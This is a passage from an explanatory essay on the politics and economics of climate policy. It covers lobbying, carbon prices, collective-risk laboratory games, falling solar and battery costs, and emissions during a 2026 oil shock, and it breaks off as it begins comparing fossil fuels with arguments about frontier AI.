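The sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying the US Congress over climate legislation between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies spent about ten times as much as environmental groups and renewable energy companies. Spending alone doesn't prove influence. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure that influence in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), a study of the carbon trading bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate. They used share prices to work out which companies would gain or lose from the bill, then estimated how each company's lobbying had changed the bill's chance of becoming law. By their calculation, lobbying lowered that chance from 55% to 42%, a large effect for one industry campaign, though the bill might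 well have failed anyway.

Companies can also support a carbon price they don't expect to pay. ExxonMobil has publicly favoured a carbon tax since 2009. In 2021 one of its lobbyists, Keith McCoy, told an undercover Greenpeace reporter that the tax was a useful talking point because it would never happen. ExxonMobil's chief executive apologised and said the remarks did not represent the company's position.

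Many governments still subsidize fossil fuels. The International Monetary Fund put these subsidies at $7 trillion in 2022, but only about $1.3 trillion of that was governments selling fuel below cost or helping with bills. Nearly all of the rest was damage that buyers did not pay for, mainly from air pollution and warming. Economists disagree about whether to call that damage a subsidy, and the estimate of its size depends on the same valuations as the social cost of carbon. The $1.3 trillion is less open to dispute, but it was unusually high because governments protected households from the price shock after Russia invaded Ukraine.

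Consumers defend these subsidies at least as strongly as oil companies do. When Ecuador's government ended its fuel subsidies in October 2019, protesters brought much of the country to a halt, and the president restored the subsidies within two weeks. Cheap fuel gets people to work and keeps their homes warm. Someone who lives an hour from the nearest town and owns an old diesel car has a good reason to oppose a higher fuel price, even if they have never seen an oil company's advertisement. Any lasting policy will have to satisfy these people, but campaigners who blame only Exxon tend to overlook them.

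### Which policies cut emissions

When governments charge for carbon, emissions usually fall. In 2024, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed studies of 21 carbon prices and found that most had reduced emissions, typically by 5 to 21%. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the range to 4 to 15%. About 28% of the world's emissions carried a carbon price in 2025, usually far below $190 a tonne.

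In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted between 1998 and 2022. They searched for sudden drops in emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport that economic growth, population and similar factors could not explain. Then they checked which policies had begun or become stricter at about the same time. They found 63 drops, averaging 19%. Most followed a combination of policies, such as a carbon price together with a ban or a subsidy. Bans and subsidies seldom produced a large drop alone, but taxes and carbon prices sometimes did. Britain's exit from coal power was one of the clearest successes.

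The study's method looks for abrupt changes, so it does not prove that more than 1,400 policies failed. It would miss a tax that cuts emissions slowly over thirty years, as Sweden's has. It also cannot always separate the effects of policies used in combination. But large, quick reductions were clearly rare, and even if every country matched the best results of similar countries, it would close less than half of the gap between expected emissions and the Paris goals.

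### The four questions applied to carbon prices

Every government in this section foresaw the harm and made an identifiable decision about it, so the answer to the first two questions is yes for all of them. For Sweden, the answer to the other two is also yes. Andersson's comparison is good evidence that the tax reduced emissions, and the tax has survived recessions, changes of government and high oil prices, although recent cuts in fuel taxes show that it can still be weakened.

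Australia's carbon price changed the outcome slightly, but it failed the fourth question at the first election after it took effect. The American social cost of carbon influenced many rules, but it also fails the fourth question, because a new president could end its use by signing an order and the people who will bear the damage have no vote.

Canada's consumer charge lasted longer than Australia's and survived two elections, but its failure is more discouraging, because most households were making money from it and the party that created it also ended it.

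## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a shared later loss

Australia's and Canada's carbon prices may have failed because the benefits came late, because most of them went to other countries, or because voters didn't trust the government. Historical evidence rarely lets us separate these causes. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time and watch what people do with real money, although the groups and the sums are small.

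### A joint target of €120

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that most later experiments adapt. Six students each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously puts €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. Nobody gets back what they put in. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep the money they have left. If it holds less, they lose all of that money with a probability they have known from the start.

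A fair share is €20 each, or €2 a round. The researchers tried three probabilities of loss, with ten groups for each.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Expected payout if everyone gives €20 | Expected payout if nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk of loss, the students were better off keeping their money, so missing the target was not a mistake. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models playing the game, also notes that the break-even risk is 50%. The failures at 90% are harder to explain, because every player in those groups would have gained if everyone had paid. The ten groups at 90% collected about €118 on average, so some missed narrowly.

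The last round shows why people hold back. Suppose a group facing the 90% risk has collected €108 and needs €12 more. A player who has given €18 has €22 left and must decide how much to give without knowing what the other five will give. The table shows the player's expected payout.

| The other five give | Player gives €0 | Player gives €2 | Player gives €4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6 | €2.20 | €2.00 | €1.80 |
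| €8 | €2.20 | €2.00 | €18 |
| €10 | €2.20 | €20 | €18 |
| €12 | €22 | €20 | €18 |

Paying is worthwhile only if it brings the group up to the target. A player does best by giving nothing if the others give €12, or if they give so little that the target is out of reach. Holding back is even safer in the early rounds, because the others have time to make up the difference.

Groups did much better in a recent version of the game. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) ran it in Bonn with 312 people, mostly students, and 15 of the 17 ordinary groups reached the target. To imitate wars and economic crises, the researchers gave other groups a 20% chance of losing their savings whatever they did, and these groups succeeded about as often. The stakes were lower than in 2008, at about €10 a player. Players who missed the target lost 90% of their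 savings for certain, and they could see a running total, which makes narrow misses less likely. Their contributions also paid for real European emission permits. The success rate of one half in 2008 is therefore weak evidence about people in general. Small groups usually reach the target when it is clear and the loss is nearly certain, though Luo and colleagues warn that their result may not hold where the loss is smaller or free riding more tempting.

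Many people expect governments to act once climate damage becomes painful enough. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti tested this idea on 540 students in Nottingham. Thirty groups played the ordinary game, with £40 each and a 90% risk. In another thirty, every player lost £1 after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 if the group was behind schedule. In the last thirty, these losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Avoiding the losses cost nothing extra, because the contributions needed to stay on schedule also counted towards the final target.

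Only 9 of the 30 groups facing small losses and 12 of the 30 facing rising losses avoided all of them. Contributions rose shortly before each deadline and then fell again, and about as many groups reached the final target as in the ordinary game. About a third of the players gave less than their fair share. The others usually made up the shortfall, but rarely could when four or five players in a group gave too little.

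A summary from the Max Planck Society, *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), says nobody can discipline these free riders. The Nottingham experiment is weak evidence for that, because players could not punish anyone. Its definition of a free rider also includes people who gave £18 of their £20. The finding about damage is more useful. A flood or heatwave hurts those who cut emissions as much as those who don't, so it gives nobody a new reason to stop free riding.

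### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Climate negotiators don't know exactly how much warming would be disastrous, or how bad the disaster would be. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separated these two kinds of uncertainty using a game whose instructions never mentioned the climate. In Magdeburg, 400 students played it once, in groups of ten. Each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal amount, then could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

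In some groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, in others the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in others both were uncertain. A spinning wheel determined the values after the students had contributed.

| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
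| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

With a known threshold, one player's contribution can decide whether the group avoids the loss. If the other nine have bought 15 chips each, the last player can spend €6 on 15 more and save €15. With an uncertain threshold, an additional €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also earns each player 5 cents. The ten players together therefore gain €2 from the chip, but the buyer gains only 20 cents for the €1 spent. The group would do best to buy 200 chips, but each player does better by leaving the €1 chips to others.

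Uncertainty about the threshold also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When they knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged.

Better science could help groups avoid the loss, but probably only if it were extremely precise about the threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg in which no group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, but four of ten did when it lay between 145 and 155.

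Hurlstone and colleagues then tried giving groups a warning halfway through the game. Their 240 players, in Perth, played the ten-round game for Australian dollars in groups of six. When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups collected that much. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, three of ten did. Four did with a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, and seven with one that narrowed it to $108–132. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. Collecting $120 also did not guarantee safety when the threshold was uncertain. Only two of the groups given the narrowest range collected $132, which would have guaranteed it.

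The 1.5°C and 2°C goals were negotiated, and neither is known to mark a threshold, so climate policy resembles the games with an uncertain threshold. Uncertainty about how bad the harm would be, which Weitzman thought was a reason to act, did not reduce cooperation in the Magdeburg experiments, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay destroyed it. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should rely less on fear of a threshold and more on measures such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) treats the spread of AI as one such dilemma and examines whether groups benefit from paying to learn where the threshold is.

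### Rewards that come later, or go to someone else

In the games so far, players received their money soon after they finished. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this. Six players again had €40 each, ten rounds and a target of €120, but they could keep whatever they had not contributed. A group that reached the target earned a further €45 for each player, while one that missed it had a 90% chance of losing that bonus. The results come from a press release, *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013).

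| How the group received the bonus | Groups that reached the target | Average collected |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees planted with the money | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The oak trees clearly made a difference, though one group in that treatment reached €116. But the treatment changed two things at once, because the benefit came decades later and also went to other people. A selfish player, however patient, would have given nothing towards the trees, yet the average player gave €9.50, so the result is better evidence about generosity than about impatience.

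The climate writer Joe Romm objected in *Study Shows Why We Need A Carbon Tax, Not R&D* (2013) that the players' contributions paid for newspaper advertisements about climate change, not for emissions cuts. Someone who cared about the climate could reasonably doubt that advertisements or a few oak trees would do much for it. Doubts about the advertisements can't explain the difference between the groups, since every group's contributions paid for them, but doubts about the trees might. Romm still thought the study supported a carbon price with the revenue returned to the public, because it would reward people immediately for cutting emissions. People also have to notice the reward, as Canada's rebate shows.

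### Generations that cannot bargain

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that delay creates a worse problem than ordinary free riding. In *The Pure Intergenerational Problem* (2003), he imagines generations that never overlap, each of which can benefit from polluting while later ones suffer the damage. Every generation after the first would prefer that all of them limit their pollution, since it would then inherit a cleaner world. But the first gains nothing by limiting its own. The second can't change what the first did, so it faces the same choice, as does every later generation. The usual remedies for a collective action problem don't work here, because neighbouring countries can make a deal and punish each other for breaking it, but people born in 2100 can't offer today's voters anything or threaten them.

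Real generations overlap, and people now alive will feel some of the warming they cause. Gardiner's argument also assumes that each generation cares mainly about itself. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested that assumption in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Their participants were people who did short paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to the economics magazine Evonomics.

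Five players formed a "generation" and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. The researchers started 20 pools in which each player chose alone. Of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation, only four were still intact after the first, and none survived to the fourth generation. Yet 68% of players took 10 units or less.

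In another 20 games, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five took the median vote, the third highest of the five. Every pool survived. If cooperative players take 10 units and the rest take 20, one greedy player is enough to empty the pool when players choose alone. With 68% of players cooperative, the chance that all five are is 0.68 to the fifth power, or about 15%. Under a median vote, three cooperative players are enough, and the chance of having at least three is about 81%. The share of cooperative players also rose to 88% under voting, probably because they no longer had to worry that someone else would ruin their effort, and this raises the chance to nearly 99%.

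The vote had to bind all five players to work reliably. When it bound only three, most pools failed. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools survived 15 generations under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol. Voting also worked less well when players had to give up more to refill the pool, by taking no more than 40 or 30 units in total.

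Two later experiments tested other remedies. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish members of their own generation, which partly sustained cooperation. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, gave players a 50% chance of being in the next generation. These players left more in the pool, but not when the researchers also played recordings of people chatting, so the effect may be fragile.

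Caring about the future can also make contributing worthwhile, even for someone who cares nothing for the rest of the group. Wolfram Barfuss and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, modelled a group whose shared environment may collapse and recover only slowly. Collapse becomes more likely as more members withhold their contributions. In a simplified example, a member gains 1 this year by not contributing, but this adds one percentage point to the chance of a collapse that would leave that member 10 worse off every year from then on. At a discount rate of 20%, the permanent loss is equivalent to losing 50 today, so the added risk is an expected loss of 0.5 and the member does better by not contributing. At 5%, it is equivalent to losing 200, so the expected loss is 2 and the member does better by contributing.

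In Barfuss and colleagues' game, members who give little weight to the future don't contribute. As they give it more weight, contributing can become the best choice if enough others contribute, and eventually the best choice whatever the others do. But the collapse has to be severe enough for each member, and in some conditions even great concern for the future isn't enough. The model also assumes that the same actors live through the collapse. That could be true of governments if they thought like permanent institutions, but not of ministers who expect to lose office in three years.

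### What people say they would give

Conditional cooperators contribute if they expect others to. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. When asked whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69% said yes. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would agree. The average guess was too low in every country.

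The survey suggests that many people who are willing to pay are waiting for others who are willing too. But answering yes didn't commit them to paying, and Canadians opposed a carbon charge that left most of them better off. If people exaggerated their own willingness, their low guesses about others may have been closer to how people behave. The gap between people's stated willingness and their guesses about others is probably real, since it appeared in so many countries, but 69% is best treated as an upper limit on the share who would pay.

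### From students to governments

Students playing with €40 each are a poor model for finance ministers, but some of the differences make the real problem look easier than the game. Players have to give up half their money to reach the target, whereas most estimates put the cost of large emissions cuts at a few per cent of income. Governments also talk to each other constantly, and talking helps even when players are unequal. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) ran a version of the €120 game in which three players started richer than the others. Two of ten groups reached the target when players could not communicate, and six of ten did when they could make non-binding pledges.

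Other differences make the real problem harder. Negotiators answer to voters at home, who may reward them for giving little. Milinski and Innocenti cite an earlier experiment in which representatives who contributed little and pushed the others to make up the gap earned the most for the people they represented. None of these games includes a player like Saudi Arabia, which earns its income by selling the oil that the others would have to give up.

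Barrett and Dannenberg's students broke their pledges when the threshold was uncertain, so in 2012 the two researchers suggested that countries might also emit more in 2020 than they had pledged at Copenhagen. As in the game, the countries' pledges fell short of the goal, and several countries, including Canada and Mexico, missed their pledges. But UNEP projected in 2019, before the pandemic cut emissions, that the G20 countries would together meet theirs. Many governments had promised little more than they already expected to achieve. The students could not do this because they were pledging a single payment, with no existing trend behind it.

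The success rates therefore don't transfer to governments, but some of the reasoning does. A country deciding whether to cut emissions by one more tonne faces much the same choice as the buyer of an expensive chip. A vote that binds everyone worked best, but it is the hardest remedy to copy because the experimenters enforced it and no world government exists to do the same. Firms are easier to bind, since they operate under national laws. DuPont supported limits on CFCs once the limits looked likely to bind its competitors too.

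## Cheap solar power, electric vehicles and the oil shock of 2026

Players in those experiments had to give up money to protect the group. Cutting emissions used to require a similar sacrifice, because clean energy cost more than fossil fuel. In much of the world, new clean power stations no longer cost more than fossil-fuel ones, and the price gap between electric and petrol cars is closing. In the mid-1970s, solar panels cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in today's money. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling them for about 10 cents a watt.

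### Who paid for the first panels

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for the next twenty years the cells were too expensive for almost all uses except satellites. After the oil shock of 1973, the US government funded research, and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory bought panels in batches, setting higher standards for each one. The Reagan administration cut the budget sharply in the 1980s. Japan kept funding its own research, and from 1994 it subsidised home rooftop panels.

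Germany created the first large market for solar panels. A 2000 law required grid companies to buy solar power at about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, more than three times what households then paid for electricity. Owners who installed panels later got a lower rate, which pushed manufacturers to cut costs. Most electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge, though much of heavy industry was exempt. By 2017 the surcharge, which covered all renewables, was nearly 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about €240 a year for a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours.

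German solar subsidies looked like a very expensive way to cut emissions. In 2010 Manuel Frondel and colleagues, economists at the RWI institute in Essen, calculated that the subsidies cost more than €700 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, when a permit in the European carbon market cost less than €20. That was a reasonable estimate for emissions in Germany, but it left out how German demand would lower the price everybody else later paid for solar panels. German politicians had also hoped to build an export industry, but much of the money went to Chinese manufacturers, and several of the largest German ones went bankrupt. Partly by accident, Germany had paid to make solar power cheaper for other countries.

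Suntech, the first big Chinese manufacturer, started in 2001 with about $6 million from investors whom the Wuxi city government had recruited. Other cities competed to attract solar companies with land and tax breaks, and state banks lent freely. At first nearly all the panels were exported. When European demand weakened, the Chinese government introduced its own guaranteed tariff in 2011, and China soon became the largest market as well as the largest producer.

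State support did not protect individual companies. Suntech's main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. By 2024 Chinese factories could make roughly twice as many panels as the world was installing, and even the biggest manufacturers were selling at a loss. Competition therefore explains much of the low price. Forced labour may also have contributed. In 2020 the Xinjiang region produced nearly half of the world's polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, and researchers have linked its producers to the forced labour of Uyghurs, which China denies.

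Batteries followed a similar path. Stanley Whittingham built an early rechargeable lithium battery at Exxon in the 1970s, and Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for portable electronics in 1991. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and about $108 in 2025, according to the research company BloombergNEF. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour battery for a family car would have cost over $60,000 in 2010 and about $6,500 in 2025. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimates that the Chinese government spent at least $230 billion supporting electric vehicles between 2009 and 2023. The government wanted to import less oil and to have an industry in which foreign companies did not already have a century's lead. For several years, buyers got the subsidy only if the battery came from a maker on an approved list,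 and nearly all the makers on it were Chinese.

### The learning curve

The cost of many manufactured products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. For solar panels the figure has been about 20%, so

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × 0.8 to the power *n*

If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings multiply production by 1,024 and cut the cost by about 89% (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). The world had a little over 1 gigawatt of solar panels in 2000 and more than 2,000 gigawatts in 2024, which is about eleven doublings. The rule predicts a fall of 91%, and the price of panels fell by about 95%.

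Early doublings also cost much less. Going from 1 gigawatt to 2 takes one more gigawatt of panels, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes a thousand more, yet each lowers the cost by the same 20%. A single country of 80 million people could therefore pay for a large part of several early doublings.

The curve doesn't prove that production causes the savings, since cheaper panels also lead people to buy more of them. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). They found that public and private research contributed most between 1980 and 2012, and that larger factories mattered nearly as much after 2001. They also credit policies that enlarged the market, because companies paid for research and big factories when they expected sales. Experience doesn't always make a technology cheaper,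 and French reactors became more expensive as EDF built more of them. Solar manufacturers make millions of identical panels and can test an improvement within weeks, whereas a reactor takes years to build on site.

### What a cheap substitute changes

In Barrett's game, a country cuts its emissions without a treaty if cutting them costs less than the country itself gains. With cheap solar power, cutting emissions can even save money. The buyer gets a lower bill, and later generations get a slightly cooler climate without anyone having to press for it on their behalf. Pakistan is the clearest case. Solar power's share of its electricity rose from 3% to 22% in four years, and the government cancelled cargoes of imported gas, according to IntelliNews' *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025*. Most buyers were households and businesses tired of high bills and power cuts. Those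 who could not afford panels gained much less, because fewer customers were left to share the cost of the grid.

Cheap clean technology also changes who wants emissions to fall. Unlike Saudi Arabia, a Chinese solar panel maker gains when other countries stop burning fossil fuels.

The discount rate still matters because the owner of a solar farm pays nearly all of its costs at the start. Suppose a farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity and produces 1,700 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt each year for 25 years. To repay a loan at 4% interest, it has to earn about 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 12%, a common rate in poor countries, it has to earn about 7.5 cents. Mail & Guardian's *Global energy crisis sharpens Africa's push for electricity access* (2026) reports that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but only 1% of its solar capacity. High interest rates help explain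 this gap. Official figures also leave out some panels. Africa imported about 60 gigawatts of panels from China between 2020 and 2025, more than twice the recorded additions, though some of those panels were in storage or had been resold.

Some restraint is still necessary. Electricity from a new solar farm may cost much less than electricity from a new coal plant, but more than electricity from an old one that only has to cover its fuel and wages. If many countries give up oil, its price falls and others may burn more. Some sources of emissions also have no cheap substitute yet. The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and research groups, estimates that clean electricity could remove about 60% of the world's emissions at little or no extra cost, mostly from power and road transport. The other 40%, from sources such as aviation, shipping, industrial heat and farming, would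 cost more to cut or need technology that is barely on the market.

### Emissions from 1990 to 2026

Fossil fuels and cement released about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, 25 billion in 2000 and 33 billion in 2010. The Global Carbon Project expects 38.2 billion tonnes in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The projection ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not fall at all. Estimates of the change in 2025 differ by almost as much as the projected drop. *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mainly oil-importing countries, put that year's rise in energy emissions at 0.4%. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which also counts industrial processes, put the rise at 0.7%.

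The 38.2 billion tonnes can't be compared directly with the 38.1 billion that the project had expected a year earlier for 2025, because it has since raised its figures for past years by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year. It raised them largely because new research suggests that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought.

Growth in fossil emissions has slowed. Emissions rose by 2.1% a year in the decade to 2014, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025), and by 0.9% a year in the decade to 2025. Over the past decade, 40 economies that produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions cut their emissions while growing. CSIRO counted only 22 such economies in the decade before.

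Emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion. All of the increase comes from land. A strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, dried out south-east Asia, so peat fires started by people spread more widely. Figures for land emissions are less certain than those for fossil fuels.

| | Share of world fossil emissions | Projected change in 2026 |
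|---|---|---|
| China | 32% | −0.9% |
| United States | 13% | −1.3% |
| India | 8% | +4.4% |
| European Union | 6% | −1.5% |
| Japan | 2.5% | −1.0% |
| Everyone else | 38% | −0.7% |

The rise in India's emissions is partly a rebound from an unusually slow 2025. India's power stations emitted no more in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *India’s power-sector emissions flat for two years due to clean-energy surge* (2026), so most of the growth since then came from the rest of the economy. US emissions fell mainly because coal use dropped back after jumping the previous year.

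China is the most important case. Coal produced 49.7% of its electricity in the first half of 2026, the first time the share had dropped below half, according to Villa Ángela Prensa's *Vea cómo China finalmente logró frenar el aumento vertiginoso de sus emisiones* (2026). Yet its coal plants generated 3.4% more electricity than a year earlier, and its grids could not use about 360 terawatt-hours of available wind and solar power, enough to supply Britain for a year. A shortage of storage and a power market that still favours coal are now bigger obstacles than the price of panels.

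### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

About 20 million barrels of oil a day used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel between Iran and Oman, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). That was around a fifth of the world's traded oil. The American-led war with Iran effectively closed the strait in 2026. In March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, according to Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock*. That equals twenty days of the strait's normal traffic. The disruption was still going on in November.

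Before the war, the IEA expected the world to use 850,000 barrels a day more oil in 2026 than in 2025. By April it expected a fall of 80,000 barrels a day, according to Axios' *Iran war projected to bring first oil demand drop since COVID* (2026), and by July a fall of about 1%. The first cuts came mainly in Asia and the Middle East, in jet fuel, cooking gas and the raw materials for plastics. Myllyvirta (2026) found in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* that China's oil use fell by 9% in the second quarter, and by 16% in transport. All earlier falls in China's emissions were mainly because of coal, but this time the drop in oil use outweighed a rise in coal use. China has nearly as many electric cars as the rest of the world combined, so many drivers could travel without petrol.

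The shock also increased coal use, because Qatar exported less liquefied gas and Asian power companies replaced some of the missing gas with coal, according to Axios' *How the Iran war aftershocks are hitting oil, coal, climate* (2026). The Global Carbon Project expects global emissions from oil to fall by 1.9% and from gas by 0.3%, while those from coal rise by 0.6%. Boshell (2026), in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?*, writes that some countries are electrifying faster while others are relying more on fossil fuels.

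Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, led a companion study in *Nature Climate Change* on the role of clean technology. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about half a billion tonnes more emissions in 2026 than in 2025. China accounts for half of the total saving. The extra saving offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise have added. Without this extra saving, fossil emissions would have risen by about 0.9%.

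The war was probably also necessary for a fall in emissions. Oil produces about a third of fossil emissions. If oil use had grown by about 0.8%, as the IEA first forecast, fossil emissions would have risen by roughly 0.5%, or slightly less if gas had been plentiful and Asia had burned less coal. They would almost certainly have passed the 2025 record. Neither cause was enough alone, and headlines that credit only the war leave out the larger one.

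### A peak or a pause

World emissions have fallen before, and they recovered each time. The figures for the falls come from CSIRO.

| Cause | Fall in fossil emissions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution of the Soviet Union, early 1990s | 3.3% | Growth elsewhere produced new records within a few years |
| Financial crisis, 2009 | 1.5% | A rise of nearly 6% in 2010 |
| Pandemic, 2020 | 5.7% | A rise of about 5% in 2021 and a new record by 2022 |

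Factories and airliners stood idle in 2009 and 2020, and their owners started using them again as soon as they could. But after the Soviet collapse, many factories never reopened. Emissions in Russia and Ukraine are still far below their 1990 levels, though growth in Asia soon offset the drop.

Glen Peters, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO who works on the annual count, thinks 2026 is another pause. In La Nación's *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (2026), he argues that if clean technology had caused the fall, oil emissions would have risen slowly to a peak and then fallen gradually, but they were still growing when they suddenly dropped by 2%. Le Quéré also expects a rebound once the oil crisis ends, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, and the IEA forecast in July that oil demand would recover in 2027. Malte Meinshausen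 of the University of Melbourne says high prices have given producers outside the Gulf enormous profits and a reason to look for more oil.

Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute in Germany thinks the peak is near or already here, because the switch to electric cars and lorries, especially in Asia, is permanent. A driver who bought an electric car in 2026 won't go back to petrol when the strait reopens. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* also says emissions might have peaked in 2025, as Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, and the agency's head, Fatih Birol, says the crisis is "turbocharging" electrification. But the agency's main scenarios hardly changed from the year before, and in the one based on governments' stated policies, oil and coal use peak only around 2030, according to Down To Earth.

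The oil shocks of the 1970s suggest that both sides could be right about different things. World oil use fell after 1979 and took about a decade to recover, but oil use per person has never returned to its 1979 level. Many power companies permanently switched from oil, mostly to coal. This time they have a cleaner alternative in solar power, and many drivers have one in electric vehicles.

A lasting peak depends on whether clean technology can cover all of the growth in demand instead of two-thirds of it. Clean technology now adds half a billion tonnes of savings each year and would have to add three-quarters of a billion. That would take a little over four years if the yearly addition grew by 10% a year and demand kept growing as it does now. Le Quéré says that faster deployment could turn the tide "within a few years". A rebound in 2027 is therefore more likely than not, but the next record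 will probably be only slightly higher and may be one of the last. The main risk to that forecast is Chinese demand. China's economy has been weak, and Plumer (2026), in *The Iran War Unexpectedly Drove Down Carbon Emissions This Year*, notes that temporary slowdowns there have misled researchers before.

### Control over prices, and over emissions

Making clean energy cheap comes close to passing all four tests. Germany's parliament knew about global warming in 2000 and passed a law partly because of it. Few people would have bought solar panels at the prices of that time without the law's guaranteed tariff, so the law changed the outcome. When the tariff became expensive, around 2012, the government steeply cut the rate for new panels but kept paying existing owners what it had promised. Spain cut payments even to people who had already built. China's decisions also lasted and had an even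 larger effect on prices, but its leaders cared more about industry and imported oil than about the climate. No government planned the combined result, in which German customers paid for a market that Chinese companies took over and panels became cheaper worldwide.

A technology needs less political protection once it is profitable, whereas a law such as Britain's Climate Change Act could be repealed after one election. In the United States, 21 gigawatts of clean energy projects have fallen through since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, but the growth of renewables slowed by only 2%, according to the Energy Transitions Commission. However, additions of fossil-fuelled capacity there also rose by 71%. Data centres were the largest cause of new fossil capacity, though their owners also signed half of all new clean energy contracts.

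World emissions fail the second and third questions. No authority set them at 38.2 billion tonnes, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was not meant to protect the climate. Governments have been far more willing to pay for new energy than to shut down the old. China started up 30 gigawatts of new coal plants in the first half of 2026, the most since 2016, and another 274 gigawatts were awaiting construction. Solar power may reduce the hours those plants run, but a government will probably have to order or pay their owners to close them early.

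## Fossil fuels as a comparison in arguments about AI

Writers on AI have drawn at least three conclusions from the history of fossil fuels. Some conclude that people cannot hold back a profitable technology. Others look to climate policy for methods that governments could copy, and critics of the AI industry expect its companies to behave as oil companies did. Most of these writers are concerned with frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, and with harms that range from lost jobs to human extinction.

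### Why some writers expect restraint to fail

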